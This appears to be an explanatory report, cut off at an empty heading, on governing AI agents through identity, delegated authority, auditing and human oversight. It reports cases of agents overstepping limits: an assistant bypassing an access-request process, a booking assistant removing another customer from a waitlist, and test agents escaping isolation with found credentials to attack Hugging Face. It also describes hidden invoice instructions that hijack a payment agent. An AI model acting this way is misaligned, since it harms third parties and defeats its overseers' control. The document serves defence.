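# Can identity management, auditing and human oversight govern AI agents before the agents set their own rules?

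## What AI agents are and what governing them involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, and it queries databases, edits files, sends messages or moves money until it finishes or something stops it. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers' queries and turn submitted documents into structured records. Because an agent uses other people's data, money and passwords, whoever deploys it must be able to tell which agent did what and on whose authority, and to correct or stop it. Identity management, auditing and human oversight are the main ways to do this.

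There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science, and finds it again among the companies that sell agents today. OpenAI defines an agent by its result, as a system that independently accomplishes tasks for its user. Anthropic's definition is based on control and requires that a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, direct its own steps and use of tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes limited human supervision in its description. These definitions share the feature that matters most for governance, which is that the system can act without a person approving each step.

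In law, an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf. An AI agent plays a similar role, but the technical definition in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) does not require it to be a legal person, so responsibility for its acts has to rest elsewhere. The same work cites two possible arrangements from the scholars Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. The law could tie every agent to a legally responsible human, or it could give the agent legal personhood and assets that could be used to pay a court judgment.

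### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from ordinary automation

A basic chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-security agency, distinguishes generative AI from agentic AI in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance it wrote with foreign partners. Under that guidance, generative AI makes content for people to use, while agentic AI connects to software and takes actions itself. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, similarly separates agents from retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering but do not plan or act.

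A language model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the system plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. "Plans" here means only that the system produces outputs that would count as planning if a person produced them. Software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. The loop allows an agent to try another route when one fails. Under the report's definition, a system without the loop is not an agent, however capable its model.

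Ordinary automation, such as a payroll program that pays thousands of people every month, also acts without a person at the keyboard. But its steps are in its code, and an engineer can read them before the program runs. An agent's steps can't be read beforehand, because a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the agent is running. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) base their definition of an agent on this property in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. An agent preparing a quarterly report might read customer records, open the financial database, fetch competitors' prices from the web and email the result, and on the next run it might do something else. Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks take from a handful of steps to thousands. Testing can show a company how an agent tends to behave, but not which steps it will take on a given day.

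Agents also come and go faster than the staff and software that companies are used to managing. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, observe that an employee stays for years and a conventional software service runs for months, while one instance of an agent may exist for a single task. If a person has to register each instance before it runs, staff will either skip registration or run their agents outside the system that requires it. Anyone with access to a model's programming interface can create an agent, so a company's list of its agents is likely to be incomplete.

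An agent can also start other agents and give them parts of its task. Coding agents already do this, with several working on a job at once. Elsewhere it is less common than talk of "agent workforces" might suggest. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design, although agents serving different employees could still interact through a shared calendar or document.

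*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. It found the specialty drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version, with a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. No single wrong output explains these small losses, so checking one output at a time, as people usually do when testing a chatbot, would have missed much of the problem.

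### One task, from the insurer to the bank

Suppose an insurer runs 400 agents that amend policies and pay claims (the insurer and its figures are invented). Each agent takes 250 consequential actions in an eight-hour day, which makes 100,000 a day across the company. If 0.1% of these are harmful, that is 100 harmful actions a day, such as paying the wrong account or cancelling a policy in error. A human reviewer who spends two minutes on each case handles 195 a day. One reviewer cannot keep up with one agent, and sees about one in 500 of the company's actions.

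For example, a claims manager at an insurer might assign an agent a claim for storm damage to a roof. The insurer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. It is also the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, while the developer is whichever company trained the model or built the agent. The manager delegates limited authority to the agent, covering only this claim and only up to a ceiling. When the agent starts, it obtains a credential, a secret or signed token that proves which agent it is. In the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe, the platform issues the credential after checking facts about the running software that the software cannot choose for itself, such as where it runs, and the credential expires within minutes.

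The agent reads the policy and the roofer's invoice, works out the sum to pay, and starts a sub-agent to make the payment. It should give the sub-agent less authority than it holds itself, only enough to make one payment of that sum to that policyholder. Reid and colleagues recommend writing the instruction in fixed fields (claim number, policy number, amount) rather than as a paragraph, because the receiving agent can stop at an empty field but may guess at what a paragraph leaves out. In their example, a booking agent receives a sentence about a contractor's trip to Sydney, assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

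The sub-agent then sends its request to the bank, a system that the insurer does not control. The request needs both authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which establishes whether that party may do what it asks. The bank can authenticate the insurer and confirm that the account may make payments, but it may well have no information about the manager, the first agent or the ceiling. The insurer has to check those itself before the request goes out, and keep a record of the result.

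The chain can also break inside the company. Suppose an agent with permission only to read documents asks the payment agent to pay a claim, and the payment agent treats the request as authorized because it came from another of the insurer's agents. Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem, but Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to it because developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

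### What identity, auditing and oversight each contribute

Identity management attaches a name to every link in that chain. Booth and colleagues propose that access systems should tell agents apart from people and tie each agent to the user it acts for, so that somebody remains accountable. A common shortcut is to lend the agent an employee's login. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that every later record then shows the employee making the payment, so an investigator cannot tell whether the employee or the agent made it.

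However, an agent with a valid credential can still act inappropriately. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, the agent could not reverse it, and identifying whose assistant it was would not have restored the customer's place.

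Narrower permissions would prevent some of this. Security engineers call the principle least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply it to an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. Kaptein and colleagues point out that permissions, as most companies implement them, govern one kind of action at a time. An agent that may both read a confidential database and send email can therefore leak data, and inspecting either step alone won't reveal the leak. At the insurer, an agent permitted to change customers' bank details and pay claims could do both within a minute for a fraudster.

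Auditing examines actions after they have happened. An audit trail is a record that links each action to the agent, its authority and the responsible person. In an audit, someone other than those responsible examines whether an organisation meets stated requirements. With a good trail, the insurer can reconstruct the fraudulent payment, search for others like it and show a court or a regulator what took place, but it still has to get the money back. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore insist that authorisation must come before the effect, since otherwise "it is not a control but a report".

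Their own experience is also a good argument for outside review. A component they had built to verify their records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The status display looked the same for a disconnected verifier as for a working one, so a company that relies on its own dashboards could miss such a failure for a long time.

Human oversight is people's ability to understand what an agent does and to correct, refuse or stop it. People can deal with cases that the rules don't cover. Kaptein and colleagues, who favour automated policy checks, concede that a person who sees the accumulated context of a task can exercise judgement that no such check replicates. This depends on the person actually seeing that context. If the insurer's reviewer gets only a name, a sum and buttons to allow or refuse, she can't know that the invoice is forged or that another agent changed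 the bank details a minute earlier. If she gets the whole history, she has two minutes to read it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer given a lot of context under time pressure may be no more than a rubber stamp. Reid and colleagues add that people come to over-trust automated outputs, and that repeated requests for approval wear down their attention until they approve by reflex.

So the reviewer depends on the record, which is of little use if the names in it are wrong. A credential protects nobody unless a person decides what its holder may do and withdraws it when something goes wrong. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that such controls cannot replace one another. Their company, Aurite AI, sells a system built on that premise, which so far runs in a small number of private pilots, and they claim no measured outcomes. Public agencies with nothing to sell recommend similar controls. CISA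 (2026), the US cyber-security agency, names six bodies from five countries behind the *Careful adoption* guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) sums up their advice as strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight, starting with low-risk tasks. Specialists therefore agree on what the controls are, but their agreement does not show how well the controls work together for a fleet the size of the insurer's.

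### Why time matters

Most governance works by writing rules beforehand and holding someone to account afterwards. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, argues that both steps depend on institutions keeping up with the system they govern, and that they can't keep up with agents. His essay is conceptual and has no measurements, but existing law gives it some support. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, assumes an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after release. That assumption fits agents poorly because they choose their actions as they go. Basic infrastructure is also missing. Hadfield and Koh observed in 2025 that none existed for identifying and registering agents, and the project that Booth and colleagues outlined in February 2026 starts with agents inside a company and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later.

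Can companies, auditors and governments identify agents, examine how their operators run them and keep people in charge of them before the agents' own conventions and workarounds determine how they behave? Agents would be setting their own rules if they came to follow practices that arose among them and that no responsible person chose. This would happen at the insurer if its agents got into the habit of accepting one another's claims without checking the invoices, and no manager had ever decided that they should.

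## Giving each agent an identity, an owner and limited authority

The insurer has to find out which agents it has before it can set rules for them, because its list of 400 may be incomplete. The company then names an owner for each agent, gives the agent its own credential, grants it authority for one task at a time, and retires it when its work is over.

### Finding the agents and naming their owners

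A company can look for agents in the code that creates them, in records of what its machines are running, and among the credentials it has issued. Oswal and Cadeddu expect these sources to differ and treat the differences as the useful result. A running program that holds a valid credential but appears in nobody's code is a much larger problem than an agent that was written but never deployed, which needs no governing. They have written a scanner along these lines but have not yet connected it to their running system, so they can't show how many agents it would miss.

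Operators can also learn from refusals. The system that Oswal and Cadeddu built blocks any action that no policy permits and shows the operator what the agent tried to do. Suppose one of the insurer's agents tries to refund a premium, which nobody had foreseen. The system blocks the refund, and a manager can decide whether agents should issue refunds and within what limits. The log has one entry for each kind of action rather than each attempt. A person usually stops after an error message, but an agent may keep retrying and could fill a log that recorded every attempt.

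Each agent on the list then needs a named person who answers for it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent without one. A team in a hurry runs the agent on an existing service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person, with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent did not need to break into anything, because the account already had those permissions. Naming an owner would not by itself have prevented the orders, but someone who expects to answer for an agent has a reason to ask why it can edit bank details.

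The owner also has to be someone a court or regulator can reach. SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, proposed in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that each agent's identifier lead back to a responsible legal person. At the insurer, the entry for the claims agent might name the head of property claims as owner, state the agent's purpose, list the systems it may use and set the largest sum it may pay.

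### Why shared accounts and borrowed logins destroy attribution

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an existing login. People now commonly give agents their own personal and work credentials, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026. Suppose the claims manager does this, and someone then changes a policyholder's bank details and pays a claim into the new account. The log shows her name whether she, her agent or a thief who copied the password from the agent's files did it. Neither she nor the insurer can prove whether she was responsible. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, and NIST says that financial transactions and the sharing of health records depend on it.

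If forty agents share one service account, the log records the same account for all of them, so an investigator can't tell which agent made the payment. The insurer also can't shut out the faulty agent without shutting out the other thirty-nine.

An agent can end up using a person's login without anyone deciding to share it. A coding agent that an employee installs on her laptop may run under her user account, with access to everything she can open. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, also lets an agent ask its user for more information in the middle of a task. NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to ask for a password. The protocol's specification advises against using the feature for sensitive information, but that won't stop a busy employee from typing in the password.

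In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent that does a job for the business should act under its own name, with permissions for that job only. He says an agent that does a task for one person should also have its own name, but each request should carry that person's identity too, so that the logs record both. At the insurer, an agent that sorts all incoming claims would use only its own name, while the agent that the claims manager assigned to the storm-damaged roof would also include her identity in each request.

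### From a running program to a token for one task

The first technical step is to establish which running program, or workload, is making a request. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) specifies how to give workloads cryptographic identities. SPIRE, the software that implements it, can check the claims agent when it starts and issue its short-lived credential. The agent presents this credential when it opens a connection, before it sends any request. Oswal and Cadeddu insist on this order. If the receiving system instead took the agent's name from the text of the request, the agent could choose its own identity.

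SPIFFE establishes which program is calling but not what the program may do. To control that, companies mostly use OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone connect a calendar app to her email without giving the app her password. An authorisation server, run here by the insurer, issues an access token, a signed piece of data that specifies what access it grants, which system should accept it and when it expires. OpenID Connect, a protocol built on OAuth, adds information about who signed in.

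The claims manager signs in and receives a token. If the agent forwarded that token to the payment system, the payment system would record only the manager, and any system along the way could steal a token that carries all her permissions. Token exchange avoids both problems. The agent sends the authorisation server the manager's token along with its own credential. The server checks both and issues a new token, which names the agent as the one acting and the manager as the person it is acting for. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* explains that the receiving application can still distinguish the agent's request from one the user made herself.

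The new token should also be narrow. A traditional OAuth permission is a broad label, such as "make payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the agent ask for permission to take one action on one resource, such as paying $8,400 on the roof claim. The payment system then checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether the payment matches what the token permits.

Anyone who holds an access token can usually use it. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a secret key that the agent never sends, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. NIST says this prevents many kinds of token theft. By contrast, anyone who finds an API key, the long-lived password that many online services issue to programs, can use it until someone cancels it. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

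Some outside services accept only long-lived keys. For these, Thakker recommends in his interview with Help Net Security that a proxy, a separate program, add the key as the request leaves the company, so that the agent never holds it. The proxy has to check which agent is asking and allow only approved destinations. A proxy that adds the key to any request is, in his words, "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He also advises checking what is stored with a short-lived token. If the agent can read a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire, it still has a long-lived secret.

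### How authority shrinks along a chain

An agent acting for someone should be able to do only what that person may do, what the agent itself may do and what the task requires. If U is the set of actions open to the user, A the set open to the agent and T the set that the task calls for, the agent's authority is their intersection:

E₁ = U ∩ A ∩ T

When the agent starts a sub-agent, the same rule applies, with the first agent's authority in place of the user's. If A₂ is what the sub-agent may do in general and T₂ is its part of the task, then E₂ = E₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ T₂. An intersection is never larger than any of the sets in it, so authority can't grow from one step to the next.

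Here is how this might work for the roof claim, with invented limits:

| | Largest payment | Claims | May change bank details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | $15,000 | Property | Yes |
| Claims agent, in general | $20,000 | Property and motor | No |
| The task | $12,000 | The roof claim | Yes |
| Claims agent, on this task | $12,000 | The roof claim | No |
| Payment sub-agent, in general | $100,000 | Any | No |
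| Payment sub-agent, on this task | $8,400, once | The roof claim | No |

The claims agent can normally pay $20,000, but the manager can't, so the agent couldn't pay that much on her behalf even if the task allowed it. The policyholder has also asked the insurer to update his bank details. The manager is allowed to do that and has included it in the task, but the agent isn't allowed to, so she has to do it herself. The payment sub-agent serves every department and can handle payments of up to $100,000. For this task, it may make only one payment of $8,400, the amount the claims agent calculated from the roofer's invoice.

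The agents should leave this calculation to a credential broker, such as the one described by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. When one agent starts another, it asks the broker for a credential and specifies what the new agent needs. The broker checks the request against the most authority the application may ever grant, and issues a token for that task alone. Engineers are developing a specification called Transaction Tokens to keep the limits attached to a request as it passes through several agents. Without something like it, the payment system might be able to identify only the last agent in the chain.

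Intersecting permissions is less helpful when an agent works for several people at once, which Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes can happen within a single task. If an agent preparing a report for an underwriter and a claims manager uses only the records that both may see, the report may be useless. If it uses everything that either may see, each of them reads things they shouldn't. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask a related question: how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. For example, an employee may be allowed to read a list of postcodes and a list of medical claims, each harmless on its own, but the two together may identify a neighbour.

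### Why authentication does not stop a confused deputy

The payment agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses its own privileges on behalf of an agent that lacks them. Suppose it has standing permission to pay any claim up to $100,000. An agent that may only read documents opens an invoice in which a thief has hidden an instruction to request $90,000 for a new account, and it passes the request to the payment agent. The payment agent checks the document agent's credential, and the bank checks the insurer's. Both credentials are genuine, so the payment goes through to the thief.

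Stronger authentication would only make it more certain that the request came from the document agent. The payment agent's mistake was using its own authority to carry out a request from an agent that had no authority to make payments. If the payment agent has no standing permission and needs a token for each payment, the attack fails, because the document agent isn't allowed to make payments and the intersection of permissions is therefore empty. Hidden instructions can't add permissions to an agent's token, even if they change what the agent asks for.

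This can happen without an attack. In the Biometric Update article, a developer recalls testing an office assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was tomorrow. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. This is one anecdote from one test, but the tester's remark was the kind that employees make all day.

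The article recommends giving the assistant permission to submit one request for one person to get viewing access to one dashboard. The permission expires if the assistant doesn't use it, and the system accepts it only once. If the connection fails and the assistant resends the identical request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The same arrangement would keep the insurer's payment agent from paying the roof claim twice after a network fault.

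Narrow authority limits the damage a deceived agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent harder to deceive. If a forged invoice puts the roof repair at $11,900 instead of $8,400, the claims agent will request a token for $11,900. That is below the task's $12,000 ceiling, so the payment goes through and the insurer loses the money. The loss is still much smaller than under broader authority, where the thief could take $100,000 each time the trick worked. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) makes the same point about refunds. An agent may have valid permission to refund a customer up to some amount, but that permission doesn't settle whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent.

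Kaul and colleagues propose a further check between permission and action, called AgentBound. It combines the agent's delegated permissions with rules signed by its owner and a description of what the action will do on the receiving system, including whether anyone can undo it. The strictest of the three prevails, so a manager's approval can't authorize a payment that the permissions forbid. This could catch an honest mistake, such as issuing a refund while the company has suspended refunds. It is weaker against the forged invoice, because the owner would need to have already written a rule that the forgery breaks. Kaul and colleagues do not claim that AgentBound defends against hidden instructions.

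### Registration or discovery for agents that live for minutes

With central registration, nobody may run an agent until the company has entered it in a register. An auditor can then see every approved agent, its owner and its purpose in one place. But agents may not last long enough for registration to be practical. If the insurer's agents take about 20 actions per claim, its 100,000 daily actions cover 5,000 claims. If each claim needs a new agent and a new payment sub-agent, the insurer starts 10,000 agents a day. At two minutes each, registering them would take 333 hours of work a day, so the insurer would need 42 full-time clerks.

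Oswal and Cadeddu favour discovery at run time. The platform examines each program as it starts and issues a credential without a person's involvement, so it can handle the 10,000 agents. However, they acknowledge that the platform can't detect an agent that never contacts it, and that ungoverned agents are the least likely to do so. The automatic check can also confirm only that a certain program is running on a certain machine, not why the agent exists or whether anyone in the claims department wanted it there.

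A company can combine the two by registering each kind of agent and discovering the individual copies. SpruceID recommends a lasting identity tied to the organisation, with permissions that expire when the task ends. The insurer might register a dozen kinds of agent, each with an owner and a limit on its authority, and let the platform issue credentials to the 10,000 copies. Discovery would then check the register, since the insurer would need to explain any program that uses its systems but matches none of the dozen entries.

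This seems the best arrangement for a company of the insurer's size, although the case for it rests on vendors' designs and arithmetic rather than measured results. One drawback is that if the service that issues credentials fails, agents that depend on it must stop work or run without control. The arrangement also does little about agents on employees' own laptops, which NIST says make a central record hard to keep. For those, NIST suggests running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine from which it can reach only what the company allows.

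### Retiring an agent

Retiring one copy of an agent is nearly automatic. When the roof claim closes, the platform stops renewing the copy's credential, which expires within minutes. Retiring a kind of agent takes more work, because it may have accounts in a dozen systems and keys from outside suppliers. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a standard that many companies already use when employees join and leave, can create, update and remove identities across systems. Booth and colleagues suggest it could do the same for agents. The owner should have to confirm that the accounts are gone. If the owner leaves the company, someone else has to take over the agent's entry.

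Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on risks listed by the Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity. They include identities that remain after their agents are gone, unused credentials that still work, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust stays the same. For example, the insurer might approve its claims agent in March without considering email, then give it an email tool in June under the same approval. The owner should therefore review the entry again whenever the agent gets a new tool or model.

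Limiting the credentials that a company issues to its agents doesn't protect against leftover credentials, which agents can find. NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain more permissions. This happened in July 2026, during a security test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents set up a channel to communicate, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update reports that the agents discovered working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another.

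### NIST's ten design tenets

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 consisted mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity should contain, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link its actions to a person's authorisation. They proposed building on existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth. They also considered Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as a connected graph and can update permissions when circumstances change.

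More than 600 responses later, on 27 October 2026, NIST published its first blueprint. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. They apply to companies' own agents and to those that consumers use. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their combined requirements:

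- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, which leads back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal and temporary, and the organisation can revoke it.
- People become involved as the stakes rise.
- What the agent is permitted to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, shows its actions.

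Separating permission from decision is the least familiar of these requirements. Many companies write limits into an agent's instructions, such as never paying more than $12,000. A language model usually follows such an instruction, but a persuasive document may cause it not to. NIST wants access decisions to be deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer, whatever the model has read. It states that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Biometric Update explains that an organisation needs this separation, along with delegation, least privilege and deterministic decisions, to stop a confused deputy. How strictly the organisation applies the tenets depends on the risk of what its agents do and the data and tools they can reach.

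NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The OpenID Foundation (2026), the standards body behind OpenID Connect, had described a similar gap in March, in response to a separate NIST request for information on securing AI agents. Its members found that people expect fine-grained control from identity systems that are still maturing, a concern the foundation first raised in an October 2025 white paper. Specialists disagree about the remedy. Ryan Galluzzo, one of the NIST authors, said at an industry conference that some want to extend the existing standards and a smaller group wants to replace them, as Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports.

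The gap does not justify lending agents an employee's login. NIST says that companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens that only the intended system will accept. These would be enough for the insurer to distinguish the manager from her agent and cap the payment on the roof claim. The unfinished work matters more when a request passes through several agents, or when the agent belongs to somebody else. A company has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the company may not be able to tell that it is an agent.

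## Identifying agents across organisations and on the open internet

The insurer both issues and checks the credentials of the agents it runs internally. But a policyholder might file a claim for a damaged roof on the insurer's website using their own agent, built by a software company the insurer has never dealt with. The insurer can't look up that agent's owner or withdraw its credential. It can refuse the claim or block the account, but it can learn about the agent only from what someone else will vouch for.

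South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, say that whoever receives a request should be able to verify that it comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do. Websites can establish little of this from ordinary traffic. A program supplies its own name when it requests a page, and Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that any other program can use the same name. IP addresses are also unreliable, because an address may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to many customers. A login identifies a customer at only one company. If one agent filed the same roof claim with five insurers, the logins would not show that the claims came from the same agent.

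The problem of identifying another organisation's agents also arises between agencies of a single government. In August 2026, Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, said that the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for identifying AI agents. His office planned to start pilots that autumn, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Cossa considered a common system essential because agencies that used to give users as little access as possible were now giving AI agents all the access they needed to work independently. An agency may well be able to identify its own agents, but other agencies have no common system for checking them.

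### Proposals for agent IDs

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, or one running copy of an agent that works for one user. The ID contains a unique identifier and links to other information about the instance, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to that aircraft's maintenance history. Chan and colleagues suggest first including the system's documentation, a record of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

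Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a fraudster's agent starts sub-agents with several AI providers and has each of them phone victims. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could also trace the calls through internet addresses, so IDs might only save time.

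An agent's ID is of little use if others can fake it. An encrypted connection prevents anyone from altering the ID on its way to the receiver. The provider has to sign its IDs so that a forger can't invent one in its name. It also has to bind each ID to what that agent sends, so that a thief can't attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) added identity binding, a connection to the law that involves authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which can be traced to the owner through a register.

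Companies and standards groups have since worked on several kinds of scheme, which differ mainly in who vouches for the agent:

| Scheme | Who issues the identity | What the receiver can verify | What a dishonest agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | The agent's operator | The request comes from whoever controls a certain web address | Move to a new address, or send unsigned requests |
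| Payment-network schemes | The network, after vetting | The network has approved the agent | Use the ordinary checkout like a person |
| Public registries | Whoever runs the registry | The agent has an entry | Register false details, or stay out |
| Credentials tied to a person | An identity provider and the person who delegates | Who delegated the task, and within what limits | Use a stolen or borrowed identity |

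### Signed web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth. The group's September 2026 draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, describes how an agent can sign its requests. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address. Each request carries that address, a signature made with the private key, and the signature's expiry time. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature, so it needs no prior arrangement with the operator.

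Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. But the signature lets a site recognise an operator it has dealt with before, and slow down or block one that has caused trouble. A blocked operator can set up a new address. The protocol isn't meant to prevent this, because Meunier and Major designed it for honest clients that want to be recognised.

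The signature may also cover less than a receiver expects. If it covers only the name of the receiving site, anyone who observes one request can reuse the signature on a different request to that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a digest, which is a short fingerprint of them. The insurer should therefore ask for a digest with every claim. Otherwise, someone who captured a signed request for $8,400 could reuse its signature on a claim for $84,000. If a thief steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its address, but sites will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until their stored copies of the public key expire.

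A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an operator states an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A site could compare the agent's behaviour with the card, although the information on it is self-reported.

### Payment networks

Visa (2025) built its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare on the same signature standard. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that Visa added an approval step, vetting each agent before giving it a key. The approved agent then sends a shop a signed message saying it is there to look at or buy a specific product, with data on whether the customer already has an account there, and may also send payment details. At launch, the specification applied only to Visa's own network. FF News reports that Mastercard also requires agents to register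 and pass verification before they can pay through its Agent Pay programme.

A shop also needs to know whether the customer wanted this particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the customer's authorisation in a signed mandate. As *Provable Authority* (2026) explains, a digest ties the mandate to the contents of the transaction, so nobody can use it for a different basket of goods. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* serves a similar purpose. An agent could still present a genuine mandate twice. *Provable Authority* cites later work by Lan and colleagues that makes each mandate usable only once.

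These schemes have not yet merged into one standard. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group known for its work on passwordless sign-in, announced that it would develop common specifications from Google's and Mastercard's contributions. Meanwhile, an agent that no network has approved can still type a stolen card number into an ordinary checkout page.

### Public registries

*AICID* (2026) proposes a public registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each entry has a permanent number and names the agent, its underlying model and its human operator. A journal could look up the number when it receives a paper. The registry is a prototype. A public number alone does not prove who is using it. Chan and colleagues found the same weakness in ORCID, the numbering system for human researchers, which has no reliable way to check that a number belongs to the person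 claiming it.

A registry can attach a public key to each entry, so that an agent can prove an entry is its own by signing with the matching private key. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes one such registry, which Kroehl's company, MolTrust, has run since March 2026. A separate credential sets out what the agent may do. In Kroehl's example, a shopping agent may place orders but may not open the shop's administration pages, and it may act at most 20 times an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

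An entry is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Credentials that lead to a responsible person

South and colleagues extend OpenID Connect and OAuth so that an outside company can check an agent's authority. The policyholder signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers his agent there. He then signs a delegation token, which states its limits and expiry time and refers to two other tokens, one identifying him and the other identifying the agent. The insurer checks all three tokens to confirm that this policyholder authorised this agent to file one claim on his policy.

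The credential could also help in a dispute. Under the law of agency, a principal may be held responsible for the actions of an agent that only appeared to have authority. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances.

How reliably this chain identifies a legal person depends on the login at its start. South and colleagues allow the link to be an email account, which a fraudster can open under a false name. A login from a bank that has checked the customer's passport would be much better evidence, although a thief may still be using the customer's identity.

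A signed request is probably enough to let an agent read the insurer's prices, but the insurer needs a credential that can be traced to the policyholder before it pays a claim or changes bank details. Engineers have built something narrower than the 2024 proposal. Neither the Web Bot Auth draft nor the data in Visa's protocol includes an agent's incident history or its links to sub-agents, so investigators would still have to trace the scam calls by older methods.

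### Loss of anonymity

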